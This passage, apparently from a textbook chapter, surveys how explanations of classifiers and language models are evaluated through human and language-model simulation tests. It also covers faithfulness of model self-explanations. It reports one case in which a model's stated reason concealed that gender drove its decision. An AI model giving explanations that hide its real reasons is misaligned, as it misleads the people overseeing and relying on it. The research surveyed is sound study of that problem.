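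*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) considers scientists who want to learn about nature from a model that predicts true labels accurately. A faithful explanation can show them what the model relies on, but the natural process may depend on something else. The paper concludes that such explanations can suggest hypotheses, which scientists then need to support with other evidence.

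## Testing whether people can predict the classifier

Unlike a program, a person may misread or forget a surrogate's rules, so even perfect fidelity does not guarantee that readers can predict the classifier. Finding out requires a test with people.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, divide evaluations of explanations into three levels:

- application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do their real work, such as loan officers deciding on applications with the help of an explanation;
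- human-grounded evaluation, in which people do a simplified task, such as predicting what the classifier will decide;
- functionally grounded evaluation, which involves no people and scores a formal property, such as fidelity or the depth of a tree.

Simulation tests with people are a form of human-grounded evaluation. Functionally grounded evaluation requires the fewest resources, but Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly for types of model that people have already been shown to understand.

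### How to run the test

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal) introduced several controls, partly because three earlier studies had shown participants explanations of the same inputs for which they had to predict the classifier's output. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) added separate groups of participants and an irrelevant explanation. With these controls, the test has six steps.

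1. Divide the participants at random into a group that will see explanations and a control group that will not. Hase and Bansal tested the same people before and after they saw explanations, but Colin and colleagues objected that people may improve simply through practice. A further group can see irrelevant explanations, in case any extra material makes people pay more attention.
2. Run the study phase. Everyone sees the same inputs and the classifier's decisions on them, and the explanation group also sees the explanations.
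3. Take the explanations away. A LIME explanation, for example, usually comes with the black box's predicted probability, so anyone who had one for a test input could copy the answer.
4. Ask for predictions on unseen inputs, and require an answer to every one. If participants could skip inputs, the test would favour narrow explanations such as anchors.
5. Balance the test inputs, so that the classifier is right about half of them and wrong about the other half.
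6. Subtract the control group's accuracy from the explanation group's to get the simulatability gain. Colin and colleagues divide one by the other instead, so a score of 1 means that the explanation made no difference.

The loan classifier shows why balance matters. Suppose again that all 50 young debtors with a stable income would have repaid and that the classifier is right about everybody else. A loan officer who ignored the classifier and perfectly predicted who would repay would match 95 per cent of its decisions. If these debtors made up half of the test cases, the same officer would match only 50 per cent, no better than chance.

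However, a balanced score does not show how well a participant would predict decisions about ordinary applicants. Someone who has learned only that applicants with stable income are approved would also score 50 per cent, although this rule predicts 95 per cent of the lender's decisions. To calculate a participant's accuracy on ordinary applicants, the tester can score the classifier's correct and incorrect decisions separately and weight the two scores by 0.95 and 0.05. Testers can also stop people relying on their own judgement by choosing a subject they know nothing about. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, asked about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens.

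Detecting small gains takes many participants. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, calculated that 50 people per group would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. On the same assumptions, detecting a gain of two points would take about 900 people per group.

### Forward and counterfactual questions

A forward question about the loan classifier might be: "An applicant aged 22 has a stable income and high debt. Will the classifier approve the loan?" The answer is no, but a participant who knew only the income rule would say yes.

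If the classifier refused an applicant aged 23 with a stable income and high debt, a counterfactual question might be whether it would approve the same applicant with low debt. It would, and someone who had read that the refusal was due to high debt and youth could work this out. But they would have no basis for answering a forward question, such as what the classifier would decide for a 40-year-old without a stable income. Local explanations are therefore more likely to help with counterfactual questions than with forward ones.

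In a counterfactual test, people can see the explanation while they predict, because it explains the original decision and they are asked about an altered input. Hase and Bansal kept the explanation visible and chose the alterations so that half left the decision unchanged. One of their questions shows how an explanation can fail to help. A classifier had judged a film review positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced this word with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied and gave no information about the new decision, which was negative. Across all the explanation methods they tested, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were correct.

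### What makes a model hard to follow

Lage and colleagues studied which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote sets of if-then rules and left them on view so that participants did not have to remember them. Participants had to work out the rules' output, say whether a suggested output was consistent with the rules, or say whether changing one fact would make a difference. The researchers ran six experiments with 150 people in each, but analysed only the 367 participants who passed the practice questions and did not take extremely long on any answer. The results therefore describe people who were already comfortable with logical rules.

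New concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that the rules used as a unit, slowed people the most. Each one added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. Each extra line added about one second, and repeating the same terms in more rules had no clear effect. To the researchers' surprise, people were slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when its conditions were written out wherever they were needed. For the loan classifier, this suggests that "refuse anyone under 25 with high debt" would be quicker to use than a definition of "risky applicant" followed by "refuse risky applicants". Lage and colleagues thought the result might be different for concepts that are familiar or recur often.

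None of these kinds of complexity clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. But people took longer to answer counterfactual questions than forward ones, and made more errors on them.

These results suggest that limiting a surrogate's size is only a rough way to make it easy to use. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), Lage, Ross and colleagues instead timed people as they predicted a model's outputs and used the times to choose among equally acceptable models. They also found that common measures of simplicity, such as a decision tree's average path length and its number of nodes (questions and end points together), can favour different models.

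*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, using linear models that predicted the prices of New York apartments. One model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same predictions for almost all the apartments, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

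The first experiment had 1,250 participants. All except a group that had no model guessed what the model would predict for each apartment before they saw its prediction. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed most accurately. Those who saw all eight coefficients guessed least accurately, worse than people who saw no coefficients. The average errors of the best and worst groups differed by $129,000, for apartments that sold for an average of $1.2 million. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national average, gave the same ranking. Showing people the full model can therefore make its predictions harder to guess if there is too much to take in.

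### Which explanations help

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation for two classifiers. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal facts to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The 32 participants, all undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 answers.

Besides LIME and anchors, the researchers tested prototypes, which point to a similar known case, and a "decision boundary" method, which shows a series of edits that reverses the decision. A composite explanation combined all four. The table shows how many percentage points participants' accuracy changed after they saw the explanations. The left two columns group the answers by task, and the right two group the same answers by type of question. Statistically significant results are in bold.

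| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal facts | Forward questions | Counterfactual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |

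Only two of the 20 changes were significant, and about one would be expected by chance even if no explanation helped. The margins of error were mostly around nine or ten points, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate benefits. The results give some support to LIME on tabular data, but little basis for ranking the other methods. The composite explanation gave people more information but produced no significant gain.

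Colin and colleagues ran a larger test on images. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the responses of 723 who passed their checks, with about 30 in each group. Participants studied 15 images in three sessions, with a short test after each. The explanations were heat maps from six feature attribution methods. A heat map that did not depend on the classifier served as a control.

The first of three tasks used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background, much like the one in the original LIME experiment. The second used two families of leaves that lay people cannot easily tell apart. The third used a classifier that often confused two species of fox. The table gives accuracy in the final session for three of the methods. Saliency maps mark the pixels the output is most sensitive to, SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM highlights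 broader regions.

| Heat map during study | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Irrelevant | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Saliency | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three sessions, three of the six methods helped significantly with the wolves and huskies, and three with the leaves. Only SmoothGrad helped with both, and none of the methods helped with the foxes. The irrelevant map was no better than having no map, so the benefits did not come only from extra attention.

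Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps failed on the foxes because they show which part of an image influenced the classifier, but not which feature of that part mattered. If a map highlights an ear, the viewer can't tell whether the classifier used its width or its pointed tip. If a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, the reason is easier to recognise. Their finding that heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions looked alike in both classes supports this explanation.

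They also found that a standard automated score for faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what drives the classifier, did not predict which methods would help people. Some of the least helpful methods had the best scores. Faithfulness may still matter, because the methods' maps also differed in appearance and complexity, which could have affected how much they helped.

### Experiments from 2026

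Baer and colleagues varied only the faithfulness of the explanation. They invented a classifier that labelled a wavy line according to whether it contained a particular peak or a particular valley. A heat map showed participants where to look, but its highlighted area covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the relevant part of the line, depending on the group. The 200 participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 more without it. They could see the map throughout, but it did not reveal the label because it marked peaks and valleys in the same way.

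| Overlap with the right place | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. Scores fell when overlap dropped from 100 to 85 per cent, but the fall was too uncertain to count as a real difference. With an overlap of 70 per cent or less, nobody scored above 75 per cent. The faithfulness of the maps therefore affects how well people predict the classifier, though a small improvement may make no difference. Even with perfect maps, some participants did very well while others scored close to 50 per cent, and only 14 of the 51 people in that group could name the pattern the classifier used. A few participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it shows how much worse people predict with wrong maps than with correct ones, but not whether correct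 maps are better than none.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two kinds of global surrogate, a small decision tree and a set of feature weights. The 340 participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, each described by six attributes. They also tried to reverse its decisions by changing one attribute, which was harder than predicting them. This second task is close to the counterfactual task that Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed. Weights helped more with wine, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped more with mushrooms, where the effects were nonlinear.

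Participants found the tree easier to use when they could see it than when they had to remember it, and their forward predictions were much less accurate without it. They did not have this problem with the weights. This supports the comment on Barnett's post that people would forget a tree's questions. It also means that a tester's verdict on the two formats could depend on whether participants can still see the explanations during the test.

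These experiments largely agree with the earlier finding that explanations help some people on some tasks. They also give clearer reasons for the uneven results, including errors in the explanation, the shape of the data and the limits of memory. Other recent work, such as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), has people and language models predict a model's behavior from its own explanations.

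### Prediction and better decisions

A loan officer who knows the classifier's three questions can predict that it will refuse a young debtor. To notice that the refusal is a mistake, the officer also needs to know something about who repays. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that predicting a model well can even make its mistakes harder to notice.

The models added $350,000 to the price for each extra bathroom, so they predicted $1.5 million for a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which was far too high. People who could see the coefficients gave estimates closer to this figure than people who saw only the predictions, although the researchers had expected those who saw the coefficients to be better at correcting it. The group that was best at predicting the model's output gave an average estimate of $1.48 million.

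The second experiment had the same result, but the third did not. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout, and that in the first two experiments people had also stuck too closely to their own guesses of what the model would predict. They tested the distraction idea on another 800 people, who did not have to guess the model's prediction. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the mistake less, but a warning about the unusual number of bathrooms removed the difference. The harm from showing coefficients therefore depends on how the model is presented. The experiments covered only lay people and linear models of house prices, so doctors or credit analysts might behave differently.

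*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction test with a decision task. Both used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI system that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The system was right 75 per cent of the time. It explained its answers with four similar meals or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

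In the prediction test, 183 people predicted the system's output and were right 64 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content for themselves, most of them with the system's recommendation and an explanation. When the recommendation was wrong, people who saw similar meals gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those who saw ingredients. The prediction test did not reveal this difference. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

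They think the difference comes from attention. Nobody can do well on a prediction test without studying the explanations, but people making a decision can accept the recommendation and ignore the rest, as loan officers with a queue of applications might well do. The evidence comes from one task and two kinds of explanation, so it shows that a prediction test can miss an important difference but not how often this happens. Explanations also helped overall in the decision task, where people were right 74 per cent of the time with a recommendation and an explanation, 68 per cent with a recommendation alone and 46 per cent with neither.

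### Why ratings are a poor guide

Asking people whether an explanation helped them is easier than testing them, but their answers can be wrong. In Buçinca and colleagues' prediction test, 62 per cent of participants preferred the system that showed similar meals. In the decision task, 63 per cent preferred the system that listed ingredients, although they caught fewer of its mistakes.

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its answer. They estimated that an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in participants' accuracy at predicting the system of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for personal facts. A modest link is possible, but the ratings could not replace a test of how well people predict the system. The composite explanation was among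 the most highly rated, even though it did not clearly improve participants' predictions.

Baer and colleagues found that ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group whose heat maps were entirely correct. This correlation is of little use in practice, because people usually cannot check whether an explanation is correct. Ratings of effort may be more reliable. Lage and colleagues found that the questions people called difficult were generally those that took them longest. People may be able to judge how hard an explanation is to use without knowing how much they have learned from it.

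### The case for simulation tests

The main advantage of a simulation test is that it can be scored objectively, because a prediction is correct if it matches the classifier's output. Nobody has to decide what a good explanation looks like. Colin and colleagues add that the test guards against confirmation bias, because liking an explanation does not make someone better at predicting the classifier.

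Baer and colleagues defend prediction as a minimal requirement, though they treat it as only one of the abilities that make up understanding. If an explanation cannot help people predict a classifier in a controlled setting, where they have nothing else to rely on, they think it is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This partly answers the objection from Buçinca and colleagues, because a bad score is a reason to doubt an explanation even though a good score does not guarantee better decisions.

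The requirement is more convincing for someone who needs to understand the classifier in general than for someone with a single question. A refused applicant may need to know only that paying off a debt would secure the loan. One counterfactual question can test whether the applicant understands this, and it would not matter if they couldn't predict other people's results.

A low score can also result from the test's design. Hase and Bansal did not let participants look back at the study examples, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. Colin and colleagues kept the examples available during the test to reduce this problem. Before attributing a low score to the explanation, a tester should check that participants had enough examples and had not forgotten them.

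## Using language models as the predictors

Tests with people are expensive, and comparing many kinds of explanation would require a large group of participants for each. Many researchers therefore use a language model to predict the classifier's outputs. A language model is a program, such as GPT-4, that has learned from large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. It can also write a surrogate after querying a black box, as GPT-6 Astra did for the stroke models, but in these tests it only makes predictions.

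In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to compare methods of explaining text classifiers. They ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation and prompt for about $7. They regard the results as an approximation that can help justify human studies but not replace them.

### The procedure

Most of these tests use a reference model, which makes decisions and explains them, and a predictor, which forecasts those decisions. The reference model is usually a language model too. When it answers a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, it acts as a classifier. It normally explains its answer in a few sentences.

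1. Give the reference model an input, and record its answer and explanation.
2. Choose an altered input that resembles the original but differs from it in some way.
3. Show the predictor the original input, the reference model's answer and the altered input. Ask it what the reference model will answer this time.
4. Ask the predictor again, with the explanation added.
5. Run the reference model on the altered input and mark both predictions.
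6. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and compare the predictor's accuracy with and without explanations.

The difference between the two accuracies, the simulatability gain, has a ceiling that depends on the starting point, since a predictor that is already right 95 per cent of the time can gain at most five points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

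normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is 10 points and the normalised gain is 0.10/0.30, or one third. A normalised gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they made no difference to accuracy, and a negative value means they lowered it.

A normalised gain of one third is a net figure. Out of 100 predictions, the explanations might have corrected 15 of the 30 errors and introduced 5 new ones. The measure is also sensitive to small changes when the starting accuracy is high. At 98 per cent, a change of one point shifts the normalised gain by one half, so a tester should also report the accuracy with and without explanations.

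### The first tests of free-text explanations

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to use counterfactual simulation to test language models' free-text explanations. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that require several facts, then had language models write ten follow-up questions for each explanation. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

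Human annotators decided whether each explanation implied an answer to each follow-up question. The researchers discarded questions with no implied answer and defined precision as the share of the remaining questions on which the implied answer matched the model's actual answer. Precision averaged about 80 per cent, ranging from 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4 and averaging about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5. It had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations.

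A precision of 80 per cent is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues did not test how well people predicted the answers without explanations. People might have predicted many of them from the questions alone. When the researchers made the models justify answers that the models had rejected, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent. This shows that the content of an explanation affects the predictions, but not that a normal explanation is better than none. Precision also excludes the follow-up questions that an explanation does not address, about 40 per cent of those generated. Chen and colleagues therefore added a measure of generality, based on how varied the questions that it does address are.

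### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues added the missing baseline. They tested 18 reference models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned the rows of seven public datasets into short descriptions and asked the models for a decision on each, such as whether an employee would soon leave a company. One dataset consisted of moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. They used 1,000 pairs of inputs from each dataset and averaged the results over five predictors.

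Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalised gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The normalised gain also depended on the subject, averaging 42.8 per cent for diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas. Among the Qwen 3 models, the larger ones gave more helpful explanations, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the proprietary models.

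Normalised gain falls short of 100 per cent partly because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. The researchers ran two models repeatedly to estimate the normalised gain that a perfect predictor could achieve. The estimate was 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B, compared with a measured 35.6 per cent, and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with a measured 34.9 per cent. Randomness accounts for about a third of the shortfall for Qwen and about a seventh for Gemma.

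In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn against treating single runs as definitive and point out that even removing a comma can change a model's answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by running each version of a prompt 30 times. They counted an edit as changing the model's behaviour only if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less common. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed a line of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters.

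Mayne and colleagues also counted the explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The share ranged from about 5 to 15 per cent across models, and was 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of "not taking active measures", but swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

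The explanation in that example concealed the effect of gender, which was not typical. In the income-prediction task, misleading explanations were more common when the altered input changed the person's education or occupation, but not when it changed their sex, race or age. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, rather than hiding social bias. None of these tasks gave a model an obvious reason to conceal its reasoning, so the results may not apply to tasks that do.

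### How the choice of altered inputs affects the score

The same explanation can get very different scores depending on which altered inputs the tester chooses. For example, one explanation for refusing the young debtor with a stable income is that low debt or an age of 25 or over would have led to approval. Suppose a predictor always repeats the original decision without this explanation, but predicts approval whenever debt or age changes if it has the explanation.

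| Altered inputs | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three that change one feature | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| The six that change one or two features | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 1/3 |
| The one that changes only income | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Undefined |

With the explanation, the predictor makes two mistakes in the second row, both about an applicant who has lost the stable income but whose debt or age has improved. The explanation doesn't cover such an applicant, so the lower score reflects its narrow scope, not an error in it. A predictor with some knowledge of lending might still get these cases right, and the score would then partly measure that knowledge.

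Mayne and colleagues took both inputs in each pair from the real data and required them to differ in at most two features. They also balanced the true labels among the altered inputs. They avoided changing only one feature at a time because that cannot show whether an explanation captures how features combine. They also avoided inserting random words or having a language model invent the changes, since these methods can produce irrelevant or impossible cases, such as a medically inconsistent patient.

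Changing at most two features keeps the altered input close enough to the original for the explanation to apply. Mayne and colleagues illustrate the danger of larger changes with an example from Chen and colleagues. A model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and justifies this by comparing their weights. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the predictor needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation does not include.

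*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compared seven ways of altering the type of question that Chen and colleagues had used. Language models wrote the altered questions freely in three of them, and the other four followed linguistic rules, such as replacing a key term with a related one or changing "all" to "some". The explanations stayed the same, but the alterations that best showed their benefit depended on the predictor. Replacing a key term usually produced the largest gain for a weaker predictor, while changing words like "all" was among the best methods for a stronger one. Adding background facts to the question left the stronger predictor less to gain from an explanation, because it was already right 62.7 per cent of the time without one, compared with 40.5 per cent for the weaker predictor.

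### Do the predictors behave like people?

In the same research, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions before and after reading its explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With 100 questions for each of the seven kinds of alteration, a two-point rise in accuracy could easily be chance. Confidence rose much more than any improvement in accuracy could justify.

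The language models gained far more from explanations than people did. Across the three models whose explanations they were given, the weaker predictor's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. These figures are not directly comparable with the human result, because the language models could decline to guess, while people had to answer every question. The option to decline may explain why the weaker predictor started at 40.5 per cent on yes-or-no questions, below the 50 per cent or so expected from random guessing. Explanations may have raised its score partly by making it guess more often.

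On the questions that people answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs about 60 per cent of the time, with or without explanations. This is weak agreement, since there were only two possible answers. Chen and colleagues had obtained a more encouraging result when they compared GPT-4's judgements with those of their annotators. On the yes-or-no questions, Cohen's kappa was 0.486 between GPT-4 and people and 0.504 between one person and another. On a task about which of two replies people would prefer, it was 0.296 between GPT-4 and people and 0.265 between one person and another. GPT-3, an older model, agreed with people much less, with a kappa of 0.339 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.058 on the preference task.

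The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. Chen and colleagues asked whether an explanation logically implied an answer, and gave their annotators rules for deciding. The volunteers had to guess what GPT-4 would answer even when its explanation did not settle the question, and some relied on details that only sounded relevant. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. So a language model can stand in for people fairly well when the task is to work out what an explanation implies, but there is less reason to think it can show how much an explanation would help an ordinary reader.

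### Explanations that come from another model

An explanation could help a predictor without revealing anything specific to the model that wrote it. For instance, a paragraph on the causes of heart disease might help the predictor infer the diagnosis that most language models would give. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains, averaged over three models in each family.

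| Family of the reference model | Its own explanations | Another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better than another model's in every family, by between 1.7 and 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But another model's explanation provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, so most of the benefit did not depend on self-knowledge. Some of that shared benefit may still reflect real reasons for the decision, because models that give the same answer may have similar reasons.

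Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged knowledge in a different way and found none. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and each other's, using the same kind of data. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. The researchers also trained models to write explanations of unusual behaviour found in real conversations. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the claims in them were confident and specific but often wrong.

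In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared several kinds of explanation for three small language models that answered questions about a passage. Each of the 1,204 pairs consisted of a question and a follow-up question about the same passage. GPT-5 mini had to predict the model's exact answer to the follow-up, including whether the model would decline to answer. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

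| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A feature attribution method identified the influential sentences and words. Quoting the sentence in a fixed template worked much better than having a language model turn the evidence into more fluent prose. Individual words gave the predictor too little context.

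Step-by-step reasoning had a clear advantage over later justifications here, but none in the test with seven kinds of alteration or in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The shared passage may be one reason. In one of Hong and Roth's examples of a successful prediction, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model had already stated in its reasoning that the passage did not mention that office, which practically gave the predictor the answer.

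Reasoning from one model also helped predict the answers of others. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for predictions of its own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for predictions of the other two models' answers. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, with a smaller part specific to the model. They also trained a small model to imitate each reference model, with and without its explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the imitation, which suggests that its benefit does not come entirely from giving away answers.

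### Predictors that solve the task themselves

A predictor may also score well by ignoring the explanations and classifying the texts itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the *ConSim* experiments and found signs of this. The original experiments tested concept-based explanations, which use words to label patterns found in a network's internal activity and show how much each pattern contributed to a decision. As in the tests with people, the predictor first studied examples and explanations, then predicted the classifier's decisions on new texts without explanations.

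The replication produced a broadly similar ranking of the methods. It also covered feature attributions and free-text justifications, using six datasets and four predictors. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 0.5.

In one condition, the predictor got only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's decisions. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Half of the classifier's decisions in the test were wrong, so even a predictor that matched every correct decision would need to match 40 per cent of the mistakes to reach 0.7 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The predictor probably scored this high because some texts mislead it and the classifier in the same way. Balancing right and wrong decisions therefore does not guarantee that a high score comes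 from studying the classifier.

Adding explanations changed few predictions. Explanations slightly raised the scores of three of the four predictors and lowered those of Llama 3.1 8B. The quality of an explanation sometimes made no difference to the score. In a task of identifying dentists, physicians and surgeons from their biographies, one method described the concept for dentists with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as signs against being a dentist. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explicitly telling the predictor to imitate the classifier, even where the predictor disagreed with it, generally lowered the scores.

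Poché and colleagues call this a shortcut, meaning that the predictors rely mainly on their prior knowledge of the task and explanations change their predictions only slightly. Explanations helped most clearly on texts labelled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where that prior knowledge was less useful. The researchers acknowledge that their results fit the shortcut hypothesis but do not prove that the predictors did not use the explanations.

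The same thing could happen with the loan classifier. A language model with no information about the classifier might predict that lenders approve people with a stable income, which would match 95 per cent of the decisions. The explanation "stable income is approved" would then have a gain of zero, though it could be useful to a person who had not guessed the rule.

### Explanations that reveal the class

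The original *ConSim* experiments hid the class names to try to block this shortcut. In the biography task, for example, "surgeon" might become "Class 0". A predictor that recognised a surgeon's biography would then have to learn from the examples and explanations what Class 0 was before it could give the right label.

Poché and colleagues found that hiding the class names rewards label leakage, in which an explanation helps by revealing those names. They designed an explanation that uses the class names themselves as concepts and so contains no information about how the classifier decides. When the names are visible, it only attributes the prediction "surgeon" to the concept "surgeon". When they are hidden, it reveals that Class 0 means "surgeon", and the predictor can go back to solving the task itself. This explanation beat every real concept-based method when the names were hidden.

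Suppose a tester renames the lender's decisions Class A and Class B. The explanation "Class A means approved" would let a predictor use its guess about stable income and match 95 per cent of the decisions. The rule that anyone under 25 with high debt goes in Class B is much more informative about the classifier. However, it applies to at most 120 of the 1,000 applicants and might not reveal what the classes mean.

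Explanations can leak the labels even with the class names removed, since a concept such as "operating theatre" would also identify the surgeons. Some leakage may be unavoidable, because a good explanation of a text classifier will often mention typical features of a class. Poché and colleagues therefore recommend including an explanation that only leaks the labels, to see whether a real method does any better.

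Their other recommendations are to:

- include extra cases that the classifier gets wrong;
- choose new or difficult tasks that a language model cannot easily solve from what it already knows;
- use several predictors, preferably more capable ones, and report the results for each;
- repeat the test enough times for a stable estimate, and report the size of any effect as well as its statistical significance.

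These recommendations also help in judging Mayne and colleagues' results. Their predictors saw the class names, so the explanations had no hidden labels to reveal, and they measured gains from a baseline without explanations. A predictor that solved the task itself would do so with or without explanations, so this alone would not produce a gain. However, the explanations could still have helped the predictors solve the task, and the datasets were popular and may have been in the predictors' training data. The comparison with other models' explanations serves much the same purpose as a leakage baseline, and it shows a model-specific advantage of only 1.7 to 4.3 points.

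The predictors in the replication were small, with at most 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and they answered without reasoning first. Poché and colleagues caution that larger models might behave differently. A more capable predictor could make better use of an explanation, but it would probably also be better at solving the task without one. The tasks were also familiar, so the shortcut may work less well for a classifier whose decisions depend on private data or unusual rules.

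## Failures that a high average agreement hides

The score is an average over the test inputs, whether a program, a person or a language model makes the predictions. A high average can hide a group of inputs that the surrogate describes badly. The average can also go out of date when the inputs change, and it gives very little information about disagreements too rare to appear in the test.

### Groups with low fidelity

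The rule "applicants with a stable income are approved" agrees with the loan classifier on 95 per cent of applicants, but the other 5 per cent are all young.

| Applicants | Number | Decisions matched | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Aged 25 and over | 800 | 800 | 100% |
| Under 25 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Under 25 with a stable income | 130 | 80 | 62% |
| Refused despite a stable income | 50 | 0 | 0% |

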